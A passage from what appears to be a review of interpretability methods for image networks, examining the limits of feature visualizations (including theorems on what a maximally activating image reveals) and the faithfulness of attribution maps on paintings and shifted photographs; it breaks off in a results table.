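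The score is probably least informative in the earliest layers. The correlation compares activations position by position, so two photographs with cats in different parts of the frame may correlate barely more than a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza. That gap is the denominator of $s$, so $s$ becomes erratic when the gap is tiny. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where it was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve, which reduces the noise but can't make the score more informative.

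A visualization of floppy ears is supposed to leave out the rest of the dog and the lawn. That would explain a score well below 1, but not why the visualization resembles the right class no more than a wrong one.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the failure

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualizations fail simply because they are out-of-distribution by recomputing the two baselines with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but lowers the accuracy of standard networks by roughly 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than an ImageNet photograph and a visualization did, except in the last few layers. They concluded that either distribution shift plays no role or the shift from ImageNet to visualizations is much larger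 than the shift from ImageNet to NINCO.

The comparison is somewhat biased against visualizations, because two NINCO photographs of one class come from the same source, while a visualization and a photograph do not. A closer control would pair sketches of cats with photographs of cats. Singer and colleagues found that VGG-16's later layers represent photographs and sketches very differently, so these pairs might also score low. If they did, visualizations would be no more unusual for the network than sketches are, though that would not count much in their favor.

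The check also covers only the last layer of one network. People mostly use visualizations on hidden units, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. One could extend the check by comparing a hidden unit's visualization with its top dataset examples, which are photographs and so pass by definition.

A visualization could also pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass, and a unit responds only to grass. A visualization of that unit showing a realistic cow on grass would activate all the usual units and pass, but it could lead a viewer to think the unit detects cows.

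### What a maximum leaves open

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues also asked, more generally, when a visualization is guaranteed to give us information about a unit.

They treat the unit as a function $f$ that maps every image $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the visualization is perfect, so the user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user then applies some rule to predict $f(x)$ for other images. The rule's error is its largest error on any image.

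Proposition 1 describes a rule that ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint $m$ of the range:

$$m=\tfrac12\,(f_{\min}+f_{\max}),\qquad |f(x)-m|\le f_{\max}-m$$

The guess is never off by more than half the range. By Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every $f$, another function $f'$ of the same class has the same visualization, and the rule's worst error on $f'$ is at least half the range.

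Two functions of a single pixel show why:

$$f_1(x)=0.02x+1.96\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

$$f_2(x)=1.98x-1.96\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ increase throughout, from a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ to a maximum of 1 at $x=1$. But at $x=0.5$, $f_1$ is 0.01 and $f_2$ is 0.99, so any value the user predicts there will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. The functions in the proof are flat over half the interval, so at the midpoint one is exactly 0 and the other exactly 1, which raises this lower bound on the error to 0.5.

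Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, predicting only whether the activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. The example defeats that too. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a list of assumptions that a user might make about the unit:

| What the user knows about $f$ | Can the user predict $f(x)$, exactly or within a set error? | Can the user predict whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
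|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimizes the average error on some data | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
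| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means the assumption doesn't guarantee a good prediction. For example, assuming the function is convex reduces the lower bound on the worst-case error from half the range to a quarter, but not to zero.

The surprising row is the linear one with several inputs, since a linear function is as simple as a unit can be. Take an image with two pixels and the units

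$$g_1=0.99\,x_1+0.01\,(1-x_2),\qquad g_2=0.01\,x_1+0.99\,(1-x_2)$$

Both $g_1$ and $g_2$ are most active when the first pixel is white and the second black, and least active when the colors are reversed. With both pixels white, $g_1$ is 0.99 and $g_2$ is 0.01. The visualization correctly shows which way to change each pixel, but not which pixel matters.

Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer can help with linear functions. Suppose the search maximizes $g(x)-\sum_i(x_i-0.5)^2$, which penalizes moving pixels away from mid-grey. Each pixel then settles at 0.5 plus half its weight. That gives (0.995, 0.495) for $g_1$ and (0.505, 0.005) for $g_2$, and in each case the pixel that matters is the one that has clearly moved away from grey. Regularizers are usually added because the raw result is unusable, but here the regularizer also makes the picture more informative. Real units are not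 linear, so this is not guaranteed for them.

### Whether the theorems apply to trained networks

Each theorem shows that a misleading twin $f'$ exists in a class of functions, but not that training would ever produce one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their twins are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn through ordinary training. They concede that it is an open problem how often networks trained on realistic data learn such functions.

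The row for trained networks offers less support than its wording suggests. For that row, the proof constructs training data for which $f'$ is the best fit, drawing the inputs uniformly from all possible images, almost all of which are noise. ImageNet's training data is nothing like this. The error is also measured on the worst of all possible images, while someone who studies a cat detector may care only about pictures that people take or draw.

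The theorems also apply to more than feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues say that they extend to dataset examples, and the same reasoning covers any finite set of test images, because an unrestricted function can do anything on images that haven't been tested. The theorems are therefore a good reason to reject the claim that a visualization alone is enough to establish what a unit does, but they are not evidence that visualizations are worse than other samples of a unit's behaviour.

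The two invented cat units from the section on sketches and paintings are less contrived twins. One relies mostly on fur and the other on ears and eyes, but both reach their maximum of 2.5 when all three features are present and their minimum of 0 when none is. A perfect visualization would therefore show the same furry cat's head for both, even though only the second responds to a line drawing. Training on photographs doesn't obviously favour either unit, and the images on which they differ are the unusual ones.

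If simpler functions are easier to understand, more linear units should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception v1, using interpretability scores from an earlier experiment with human participants. They started from photographs that strongly activated a unit, optimized them further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps were easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, was unrelated to interpretability (0.02). The researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

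### What people can predict from a visualization

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2021) tested how useful visualizations of real units are. Participants saw visualizations that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then had to say which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, but people who saw photographs as examples instead of visualizations did even better.

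Their success doesn't contradict Theorem 2, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, because a rule can work for the units tested and fail for others. The task was also easier than the one in the theorem, because one photograph activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. The experiment therefore didn't test the middle of the activation range, where the twins differ.

In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand which part of an image causes a unit's response. They showed participants the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and asked which version would activate the unit more. They found no evidence that visualizations gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives, and people again did better with natural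 examples.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel took part in both of these studies and in *Don't trust your eyes*, so the three papers are not independent. But Fel and colleagues, who were promoting their own visualization method, got a similar result for the standard method. They ran the covered-square task with 174 people on output units of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People who saw standard visualizations did not do significantly better than people who saw none.

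The test images in these experiments were all natural images, which gives photographs an advantage as examples because they come from the same kind of source. Photographs might be less helpful for predicting how a unit responds to charcoal drawings. A visualization that isolates an outline might be more helpful for drawings, or it might be less helpful too, but nobody in these studies tested this.

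### Visualizations held closer to photographs

If visualizations fail because they are so unlike photographs, an obvious remedy is to make them more alike. Fel and colleagues do this by fixing how strong each wave pattern in the image is. Their method, MACO, describes the image by its Fourier transform

$$z=r\,e^{i\varphi}$$

where the magnitude $r$ gives the strength of each pattern and the phase $\varphi$ gives its position. MACO sets $r$ to the average over ImageNet and lets the optimizer change only $\varphi$. Fine patterns can then never become stronger than they are in an average photograph. Experiments on human vision motivated the choice, because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

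Fel and colleagues measured how far a visualization's internal activations are from those of photographs of the same class. For three networks, the distance was 19 to 40% smaller with MACO than with the standard method. In the covered-square task, people predicted the units' responses significantly better with MACO than with standard visualizations. The experiment had no group that saw dataset examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

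There is a trade-off between how natural a visualization looks and how strongly it activates the unit. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops and added noise, the class score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images moved further from photographs. The image that activates a unit most strongly differs from the most natural image of its concept, and the regularizer determines where between them the visualization falls.

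How well MACO works also seems to depend on the set-up. When Fel and colleagues made MACO images from a ResNetV2 and had six other networks classify them, accuracy ranged from 82 to 97%. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognized only 29.4% of the MACO images made from ResNet-50 itself. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, and probably differed in other settings that matter.

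VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution in each channel as those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing an activation as earlier methods do. The photographs show either the class or whatever activates a hidden unit most. To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts both and penalizes the squared differences between values of the same rank. If a channel's activations are 5, 1 and 3 in the synthetic image and 4, 2 and 0 in the reference, it compares 5 with 4, 3 with 2 and 1 with 0. An image tiled with dog faces has too many high values in the channels that respond to dog faces, so the penalty discourages the repetition typical of older visualizations.

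ResNet-50 recognized 99.9% of VITAL's images. CLIP, which was not used to make them, recognized 66.6%, close to its 69.1% on real photographs and far above its 12.9% on MACO images. In a study with 58 people, descriptions that participants wrote in their own words were closer to the correct class for VITAL's images than for those from the other methods.

But the recognizable dog may now come from the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues raise this objection against methods that use a learned image generator, and it applies to their own method in a weaker form. If birds in the references usually stand on grass, matching the activations will add grass to the picture of a "beak" unit. For hidden units, they therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, computed with an attribution method, so the quality of the visualization depends on the quality of that method.

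### Passing the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run their check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit. A penalty with strength $\lambda$ keeps the activations in an early layer close to those of the original photograph.

The paper used Pearson correlation to compare accentuated images, ordinary visualizations and photographs. Ordinary visualizations did badly again. Accentuated images passed, and they resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. The paper calls them "super-natural". A likely reason for the close resemblance is that exaggerating the features of a class moves an image towards the class average, which is closer to the individual members than they are to each other.

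Passing the check is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method starts from a photograph and penalizes changes in the same activations that the check measures. With a very large $\lambda$, it would return the original photograph, which would pass the check without explaining anything. VITAL also matches the activations of photographs, so a high score would be unsurprising there. Görgün and colleagues instead evaluated VITAL by recognition, realism and human ratings. The 2024 rerun of the check appears to be the only one published so far.

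Accentuation can also add features that the network did not detect in the original photograph. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, parts of the animal came to look like a school bus, although the iguana had strongly suppressed that class. They therefore combine the accentuated image with an attribution map that hides changes in unimportant regions.

Their human test was small and its result was uncertain. Participants saw a photograph that activated a unit for an unusual reason, then chose which of two similar photographs would also activate it. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with dataset examples and 58.4% with accentuated images. The researchers had picked photographs that differed from the unit's top dataset examples, which put those examples at a disadvantage. They report a statistically significant advantage for accentuation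 (p = 0.021), but the standard errors in their table are about 5 percentage points, twice the difference between accentuation and dataset examples.

### Using visualizations to find hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploration, but not for confirmation, and they advise combining it with dataset examples. A visualization may suggest that a unit detects fur, for example. Researchers then need to test this on photographs with and without fur, and on drawings if the label "fur" is supposed to cover them.

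In their *AI Frontiers* essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a decade of work on the inner parts of networks has brought "roughly nonexistent" returns, and feature visualization is their first example. They object that units often respond to several unrelated things, and that visualizations look strange and abstract unless somebody has picked the good ones.

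The first objection is mainly about networks. Visualization helped researchers discover such mixed units, so it has been modestly useful for exploration. VITAL's results partly address the second objection, since people could describe its pictures quite well. However, an easily described picture can still misrepresent the unit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also make a more general argument in the essay, which is harder to answer. They say that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the rare cases, where the risks often lie. Feature visualization is an extreme example, because it reduces a unit's behaviour on all possible images to one or a few pictures that activate it very strongly. This is a strong argument against treating the picture as a finding. It doesn't justify abandoning the tool, because the picture can still suggest a hypothesis, and a hypothesis doesn't have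 to cover the rare cases before anyone has tested it.

Current papers differ in how much they conclude from visualizations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes directions that simple classifiers learned for concepts such as "boat" and "cat". It finds exaggerated features related to the concepts, checks that they agree with typical examples, and concludes only that this suggests "a degree of alignment". *SALVE* (2025) visualizes the features of a sparse autoencoder and describes the method as "revealing the visual pattern it has learned to detect". A synthesized image can't establish this, because it is a claim about how the feature behaves on real images.

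## Attribution maps on paintings

Spratt (2018), in *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*, ran pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art through an online Grad-CAM demonstration, which returned a label and a heatmap for each. It labeled El Greco's *Christ Healing the Blind* "carousel" and highlighted places outside the central scene of the miracle. It labeled a thirteenth-century icon of the Madonna and Child "book jacket" and highlighted the Virgin's face but not the child. It labeled leaves of ancient parchment "honeycomb", and part of the heatmap fell on the mat beneath them.

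All three labels are ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has no class for a miracle or a Madonna, so the classifier could hardly have given a good label. The map for "carousel" can't show whether the network detected Christ, so a viewer who concludes that it failed to detect him has misread the map.

A map for a wrong answer can still help explain the mistake. Spratt also tried Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe clutching her coat collar. A captioning network produced "a man is holding a cell phone in his hand", and its map highlighted her hands. The classifier answered "neck brace", and its map highlighted the top of the collar. Both maps make the errors easy to understand, but the error on the El Greco is harder to explain. Spratt suggests that the painting's overlapping scenes resemble a carousel, but the map would also fit other explanations, such as the colours of the robes,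 and it may be unfaithful.

### What CLIP's maps find in paintings

With CLIP, a researcher can map a term such as "snake" or "Saint Sebastian" onto a painting instead of using the nearest ImageNet class. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods for mapping where a painting matches a term, without training CLIP on art.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and LeGrad all use gradients, but they weight and combine them differently and draw on different layers. ScoreCAM uses each channel's activation grid as a mask over the image and weights the channel by how well the masked image matches the text. This takes 3,072 runs of the network per map, so gScoreCAM keeps only about 300 channels. CLIP Surgery changes CLIP's attention and how information moves through the network to get cleaner maps.

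The test used 1,845 paintings, 1,037 from the IconArt collection and 808 from ArtDL, on which annotators had drawn boxes around figures and attributes. For each map, Schneider kept the area above a threshold and drew a box around its largest connected piece. The box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the annotated box was at least 0.3. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes. Small objects are those that cover less than 1% of the painting.

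| Method | IconArt, all | ArtDL, all | ArtDL, small objects | ArtDL, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8 | 52.3 | 20.7 | 74.9 |
| LeGrad | 27.2 | 43.8 | 17.8 | 70.4 |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 66.3 |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1 | 35.6 | 6.7 | 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 27.9 |
| LayerCAM | 17.8 | 24.8 | 5.8 | 45.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 48.9 |

These scores are inflated because each method used the threshold that worked best on the paintings it was tested on. With a stricter requirement of 0.5, CLIP Surgery's score on ArtDL fell to 30.2% and Grad-CAM's to 7.0%. IconArt is harder partly because 46% of its annotated objects are small, compared with 19% in ArtDL.

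Schneider concludes that the gradient-based methods transfer poorly to iconographic material. But the experiment included no photographs, so it can't show how much of their poor performance is due to the paintings. Grad-CAM might do badly with this version of CLIP on any image. LeGrad also ran on a different CLIP model from the other methods, so its score reflects the model as well as the method.

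CLIP Surgery changes the computation it is meant to explain, so its lead does not make it the most faithful method. Schneider advises reading its maps as approximations of the model's attention, not as full accounts of what each region contributed.

### "Snake" and "lustful"

In a second experiment, Schneider showed 33 students from two German universities seven artworks, each with two target words. Most had only basic knowledge of art history. For each word, they marked the regions they thought relevant, then ranked the seven methods' maps by how well they matched those regions. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest on average, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM lowest.

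Schneider measured agreement between participants using Kendall's $W$:

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ people rank $n$ maps, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each map's rank total and the average total. If three people rank three maps identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so $S$ is 18 and $W$ is 1. If their rankings give every map the same total of 6, $W$ is 0.

Agreement was high for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* (0.71), for "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (0.62) and for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge* (0.83). It was low for "lustful" in Bartholomeus van der Helst's *The Musician*. Schneider argues that this is because a snake has a definite place in the picture, while lustfulness is an interpretation that people may attach to a face, a gesture or the whole scene.

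That is plausible, but $W$ measures whether people agreed with one another, not whether the maps were good. Seven bad maps would produce a high $W$ if everyone agreed on which was worst. A low $W$ for "lustful" could mean that people saw lust in different places, or that all seven maps seemed equally useless. The explanation also doesn't fit every example. Agreement was low for "Sphinx" too, although the Sphinx is a visible figure with a definite position.

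Specialist knowledge matters as well as concreteness. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. Schneider's conclusion lists "Virgin Mary" among the targets with lower accuracy, but in the first experiment CLIP Surgery correctly boxed 85.8% of the large figures of Mary in IconArt. The participants' mistakes are therefore poor evidence that CLIP also mistook other women for Mary.

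In Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM weakly highlighted both thieves for the word "thief", while LeGrad highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider infers that CLIP has no concept of "thief" that transfers to this scene, perhaps because it was trained mostly on photographs. The maps might also disagree because some of them are unfaithful. Painting out the thieves could help to test this. If CLIP's score for "thief" doesn't change, CLIP wasn't using them, and a faithful map wouldn't highlight them.

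### A map for every word of a description

Multimodal language models describe a painting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal model, to describe the content and style of the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt. They then made a separate map for each token.

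A raw map measures how strongly each patch of the image supports the token. The trouble is that the model has already processed its own earlier words. After it has written "horse", the raw map for "rider" tends to spread onto the horse. The token activation map subtracts this interference:

$$A_i = r_i - s\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the raw map for token $i$, the $r_j$ are the maps of earlier tokens, $c_{ij}$ depends on how similar the two tokens are as text, and $s$ is the scale that gives the best fit. A filter then removes isolated specks. The correction makes maps tidier, but it may remove real evidence. For example, a horse is good evidence that the person on it is a rider, so if the model relied on the horse, a faithful map for "rider" should include it.

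Another language model sorted 12,878 words and phrases from the descriptions into five types. Fanelli and colleagues averaged the maps within each phrase and measured the spread of the result with normalized entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i/\log N$, where $p_i$ is cell $i$'s share of the map's total and $N$ is the number of cells. $H$ is 0 if the whole total falls in one cell and 1 if the map is uniform.

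| Type of phrase | Example | Entropy | Share of map in hottest 10% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named figure | "Madonna" | 0.949 | 31.2% |
| Visible object | "woman" | 0.953 | 30.3% |
| Artist, title or date | "Leonardo da Vinci" | 0.960 | 28.2% |
| Style | "loose brushwork" | 0.965 | 26.4% |
| Mood | "serene" | 0.968 | 25.9% |

Concrete phrases have more concentrated maps than interpretive ones, in line with Schneider's contrast. Maps for longer phrases look more diffuse because they average more maps, but concrete phrases still had more concentrated maps when Fanelli and colleagues compared phrases of the same length. With thousands of phrases, the difference is statistically clear.

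The difference in entropy is also small. On a grid of 1,000 cells, a map spread evenly over about 720 cells has an entropy of 0.953, and one spread evenly over about 800 has an entropy of 0.968. The averages don't support the impression from the displayed examples that the map for an object is concentrated in one region while the map for a mood covers the canvas.

A diffuse attribution map may also be correct for style, since brushwork can run across a whole painting, so *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Fanelli et al., 2026) breaks images into patches and looks for recurring visual concepts behind a model's style predictions. The paper reports that art historians found 73% of those concepts coherent, though a concept can be coherent without having influenced the prediction.

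Attribution maps also accompany wrong answers when the model names a painting's artist or title. The model was right about 82% of the time when it named an artist, but only about 28% of the time when it gave a title. It once correctly attributed *Luncheon on the Grass* to Manet but called it *Olympia*, another of his paintings. Neither the spread nor the strength of a map distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so a viewer can't use them to catch a wrong title.

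One statistic did help slightly to distinguish correct artists from wrong ones. On average, 93% of the measured evidence for correct artists came from the image rather than the preceding text, compared with 85% for wrong ones. There was no significant difference for titles. Even for artists, the difference disappeared when Fanelli and colleagues compared each name with the rest of the same description, so the statistic reflects the description as a whole more than the name.

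They also compared the maps with outlines from SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever matches a phrase. The average intersection over union was 0.233 for visible objects and 0.194 for named figures, even though named figures had the most concentrated maps. SAM 3 is an imperfect reference. It found nothing for 35% of the objects and 46% of the named figures, and the averages leave these out. In Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, it outlined the two cherubs as well as the Christ Child, while the token map correctly concentrated on the child.

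### Networks trained on paintings of saints

Paintings are in-distribution inputs for a network trained on paintings. In *A Data Set and a Convolutional Model for Iconography Classification in Paintings*, Milani and Fraternali (2020) built the ArtDL collection of 42,479 images and fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to recognize ten saints. Retraining most layers worked best and retraining only the final classifier worked worst, which fits earlier evidence that units learned from photographs need to change for art.

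The network's F1 score averaged 70% across the saints. This score combines the share of the network's answers that were right with the share of each saint's paintings it found. It was 92% for the Virgin Mary but only 42% for Paul, whom painters mostly show as an ordinary bearded man, rarely with his sword.

Class activation maps (CAMs, the predecessors of Grad-CAM) often highlighted the attributes that art historians use to identify saints. In the paintings shown, these included Mary Magdalene's ointment jar, Jerome's lion, the arrows in Sebastian's body and the white cord of Francis's habit. These results make much more sense than the El Greco carousel example, but Milani and Fraternali chose which paintings to show.

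*Comparing CAM Algorithms for the Identification of Salient Image Features* (Pinciroli Vago, Milani and colleagues, 2021) measured how well class activation maps overlap with 2,957 boxes drawn around attributes in 823 paintings. Its best-known result is an average intersection over union of 55% for Grad-CAM. Fanelli and colleagues describe this as overlap with annotated iconographic elements, but the original paper reports it for boxes around the whole saint, and a standing figure is much easier to find than the keys in his hand.

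As the first step in drawing the boxes, the researchers also kept only paintings on which all four methods they compared passed a minimum score, so the 55% probably describes the easier paintings. For attributes, that minimum was an intersection over union of just 0.165. Saints often stand in the middle of a painting, but the researchers don't report how well a fixed box there would have done.

Grad-CAM's box reached an overlap of 0.5 for 61% of saints on the art-trained network, compared with 7% of Schneider's ArtDL targets on CLIP. Training on art may well improve the maps, but these figures can't show by how much, because Schneider's 59 targets included many small attributes and were not filtered in the same way.

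The ranking of methods needs similar caution. Plain CAM scored 49% where Grad-CAM scored 55%. The network averages each channel $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and multiplies the average by a class weight $w^c_k$. The gradient of the class score is therefore $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, and Grad-CAM becomes

$$L^c=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big)$$

which is the plain CAM with negative values set to zero and a constant factor. If both methods used the same class score, the six points must come from clipping, rescaling or some other detail of the implementation, and not from better information about the network.

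Some apparent localization errors were informative. On paintings of Jerome, maps highlighted an hourglass and the wilderness, both signs of the saint that the annotators hadn't boxed. In a *Baptism of Christ*, all the methods highlighted Christ as well as John the Baptist. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues attribute this to the training paintings, which usually show John baptizing Christ. If the network does use Christ as evidence for John, a faithful map will score low on overlap with John's box, as in the earlier example of the car and the road.

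Training on art doesn't guarantee compact maps either. In *Proposals Generation for Weakly Supervised Object Detection in Artwork Images*, a class activation baseline's highlighted areas spread over entire paintings from a later version of ArtDL. A detector trained using that baseline focused better on the relevant saints.

### From a good map to a suitable model

Baldrati, Bertini and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval*, adapted Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps of the image regions that matched a written description of the artwork. They did this before testing whether CLIP could identify artworks in NoisyArt, a collection of web images. In four examples, the heatmaps highlighted what the researchers judged to be the most significant parts, which "made us confident that CLIP would work very well" on art.

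With a small classifier on top, CLIP correctly identified 86.6% of the test images, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier method. Without any training on NoisyArt, it reached 60.3%, compared with 34.9%, though Baldrati and colleagues warn that CLIP's undisclosed training data may have included some of the same images.

But the support for the conclusion comes from these results, with very little from the four maps. The task was to recognize a particular artwork, not the kind of thing it depicts. A network whose maps highlight the Virgin in every Madonna might still be unable to tell one Madonna from another. A network might also identify a painting by an unusual background and produce a map that looks wrong. Baldrati and colleagues don't compare the maps of artworks that CLIP identified correctly with those of artworks it missed, which would have shown whether the maps help predict its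 performance.

### Covering or repainting the region

An attribution map can highlight a painting's subject for reasons unrelated to what the network used. Painters tend to put the subject near the middle and light it well, so a method that favours bright or detailed areas will often highlight it. Frank and Frank (2020), in *Analysis of Dutch Master Paintings with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to distinguish Rembrandt's portraits from those of his students and contemporaries. Grad-CAM highlighted the brightest parts of a face, although portraits that the network classified differently had similar lighting. They concluded that Grad-CAM shows which areas of an image a network relies on, but not which features it detects there.

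They preferred to cut a painting into overlapping tiles and have the network score each tile separately. The network's score for the painting is the average of the tile scores, so a map of the tiles shows how each part contributed. In the *Portrait of Johannes Wtenbogaert*, the network scored one hand as very unlikely to be by Rembrandt, and a leading Rembrandt scholar had also suspected that an assistant painted the hands. In *Flora*, however, the same scholar doubted a hand that the network attributed to Rembrandt. This disagreement raises a question about the network's accuracy, not about whether the map correctly shows how the network reached its score.

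Most classifiers process the painting as a whole, so testing their maps requires changing the painting. Suppose a network labels a painting "Jerome" and the map highlights the lion. One can cover the lion with colours from the surrounding landscape and measure how far the score for "Jerome" falls, then do the same for an equally large area that the map does not highlight. If the score falls much further when the lion is covered, the result supports the map. Repeating the test with several different fillings is advisable because the altered painting is itself an unusual input, as with deletion scores.

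Covering one region at a time can miss evidence when another region is enough by itself to produce the same score. Suppose either the lion or the cardinal's red hat is enough for a "Jerome" score of 5. Covering only one of them leaves the score at 5, while covering both brings it to 0. A map that highlights both would be right, but testing each region separately would seem to refute it.

Repainting can reveal which feature of the region mattered. If replacing the lion with a dog in the same pose and colours leaves the score unchanged, the network wasn't relying on anything specific to lions. Adding a lion to a painting of Peter would test whether a lion alone can raise the score for "Jerome". Repainting could also expose shortcuts. *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (2025) found that Grad-CAM maps for a price-prediction model sometimes highlighted large plain backgrounds, which may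 reveal the artist or the period. Repainting the background in another plain colour would show whether the predicted price depends on it.

None of these studies of artworks reports such a test of its finished maps. ScoreCAM comes closest, since it masks the image to weight each channel, but it doesn't test the map made by adding the channels together. For generated descriptions, one could paint out the village in a landscape, give the model the same opening words and measure how probable "village" still is as the next word. If the probability hardly changes, the word came mostly from the preceding text or the rest of the picture, even if its map covered exactly the village. Testing "lustful" would need several versions of *The Musician*, each with a different expression, gesture or setting, because covering a single region could miss a quality that depends on how expression, gesture and setting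 combine.

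## Attribution maps measured on new kinds of photograph

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, tested attribution maps on photographs from sources not used in training. They used insertion and deletion, which track the probability of the class as regions are restored or covered in order of importance. They found that insertion scores fell sharply on the new photographs and concluded that the explanations had become unreliable. None of the studies of paintings checked its finished maps by covering or restoring regions.

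### Choosing regions one at a time

Gupta and colleagues studied subset selection, which builds a map by choosing regions of a photograph one at a time. A program first divides the photograph into grid squares or superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels that follow visible edges. An ordinary attribution method makes a first estimate of which regions are important. The program then tries adding each remaining region, keeps the one that raises a score most, and repeats, ranking the regions in the order it selects them.

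Suppose a bird's head alone gives a score of 0.5, its beak 0.45 and its wing 0.4. The program picks the head first. If head and beak together score 0.55, and head and wing 0.8, it picks the wing next, because the beak adds little to the head. A score is called submodular if each region adds less to it as the selection grows. If the score also never falls when a region is added, picking regions one at a time in this way reaches at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible score for a selection of that size.

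Gupta and colleagues say that their scores have both properties. Jiao and colleagues use a similar search but don't assume this for a real network. Their caution seems justified, because two regions that each contain half of a bird's head may be worth little separately and a lot together, which breaks the rule.

In the version that Jiao and colleagues use, one part of the score is the class probability when only the selected regions are visible, and another is one minus the class probability when those regions are hidden. These are almost exactly the heights of the insertion and deletion curves. Subset selection therefore does well on insertion and deletion partly because it searches for rankings that do well on them.

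### The uncertainty term

Gupta and colleagues replaced the confidence part of the score with a measure of how normal the network's internal responses are. They add random noise to the network's weights, run the network on the candidate regions, and record how sensitive the output is to each layer's activations. The noise is stronger when the input's features are far from the training average. Averaging over several runs gives a list of sensitivities $d$, one per layer. The program compares it with the lists from training images, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

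$$s=\sqrt{(d-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(d-\mu)},\qquad \text{confidence}=1-\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

The distance $s$ counts a deviation more heavily in directions where training images vary little, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The search favours regions that produce ordinary sensitivities. Because the rescaling uses the smallest and largest $s$ in the batch, the most normal candidate always gets a confidence of 1, even if every candidate is far from the training images. So the term can help rank regions, but it can't show that a whole photograph is unlike the training images.

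### Birds, household objects and altered photographs

The in-distribution set for classification was CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species. Gupta and colleagues paired it with three others:

- North American Birds, a related collection with 555 species
- 50 non-animal categories from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs of everyday things
- CUB photographs altered with noise and geometric changes

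The table gives insertion (higher is better), then deletion (lower is better). HSIC, the attribution method from *Making Sense of Dependence*, supplies the first estimate. SEEDS and SLICO are two ways of making superpixels.

| Regions and method | CUB | North American Birds | CIFAR-100 objects | Altered CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, HSIC alone | 0.684 / 0.065 | 0.372 / 0.034 | 0.105 / 0.045 | 0.142 / 0.025 |
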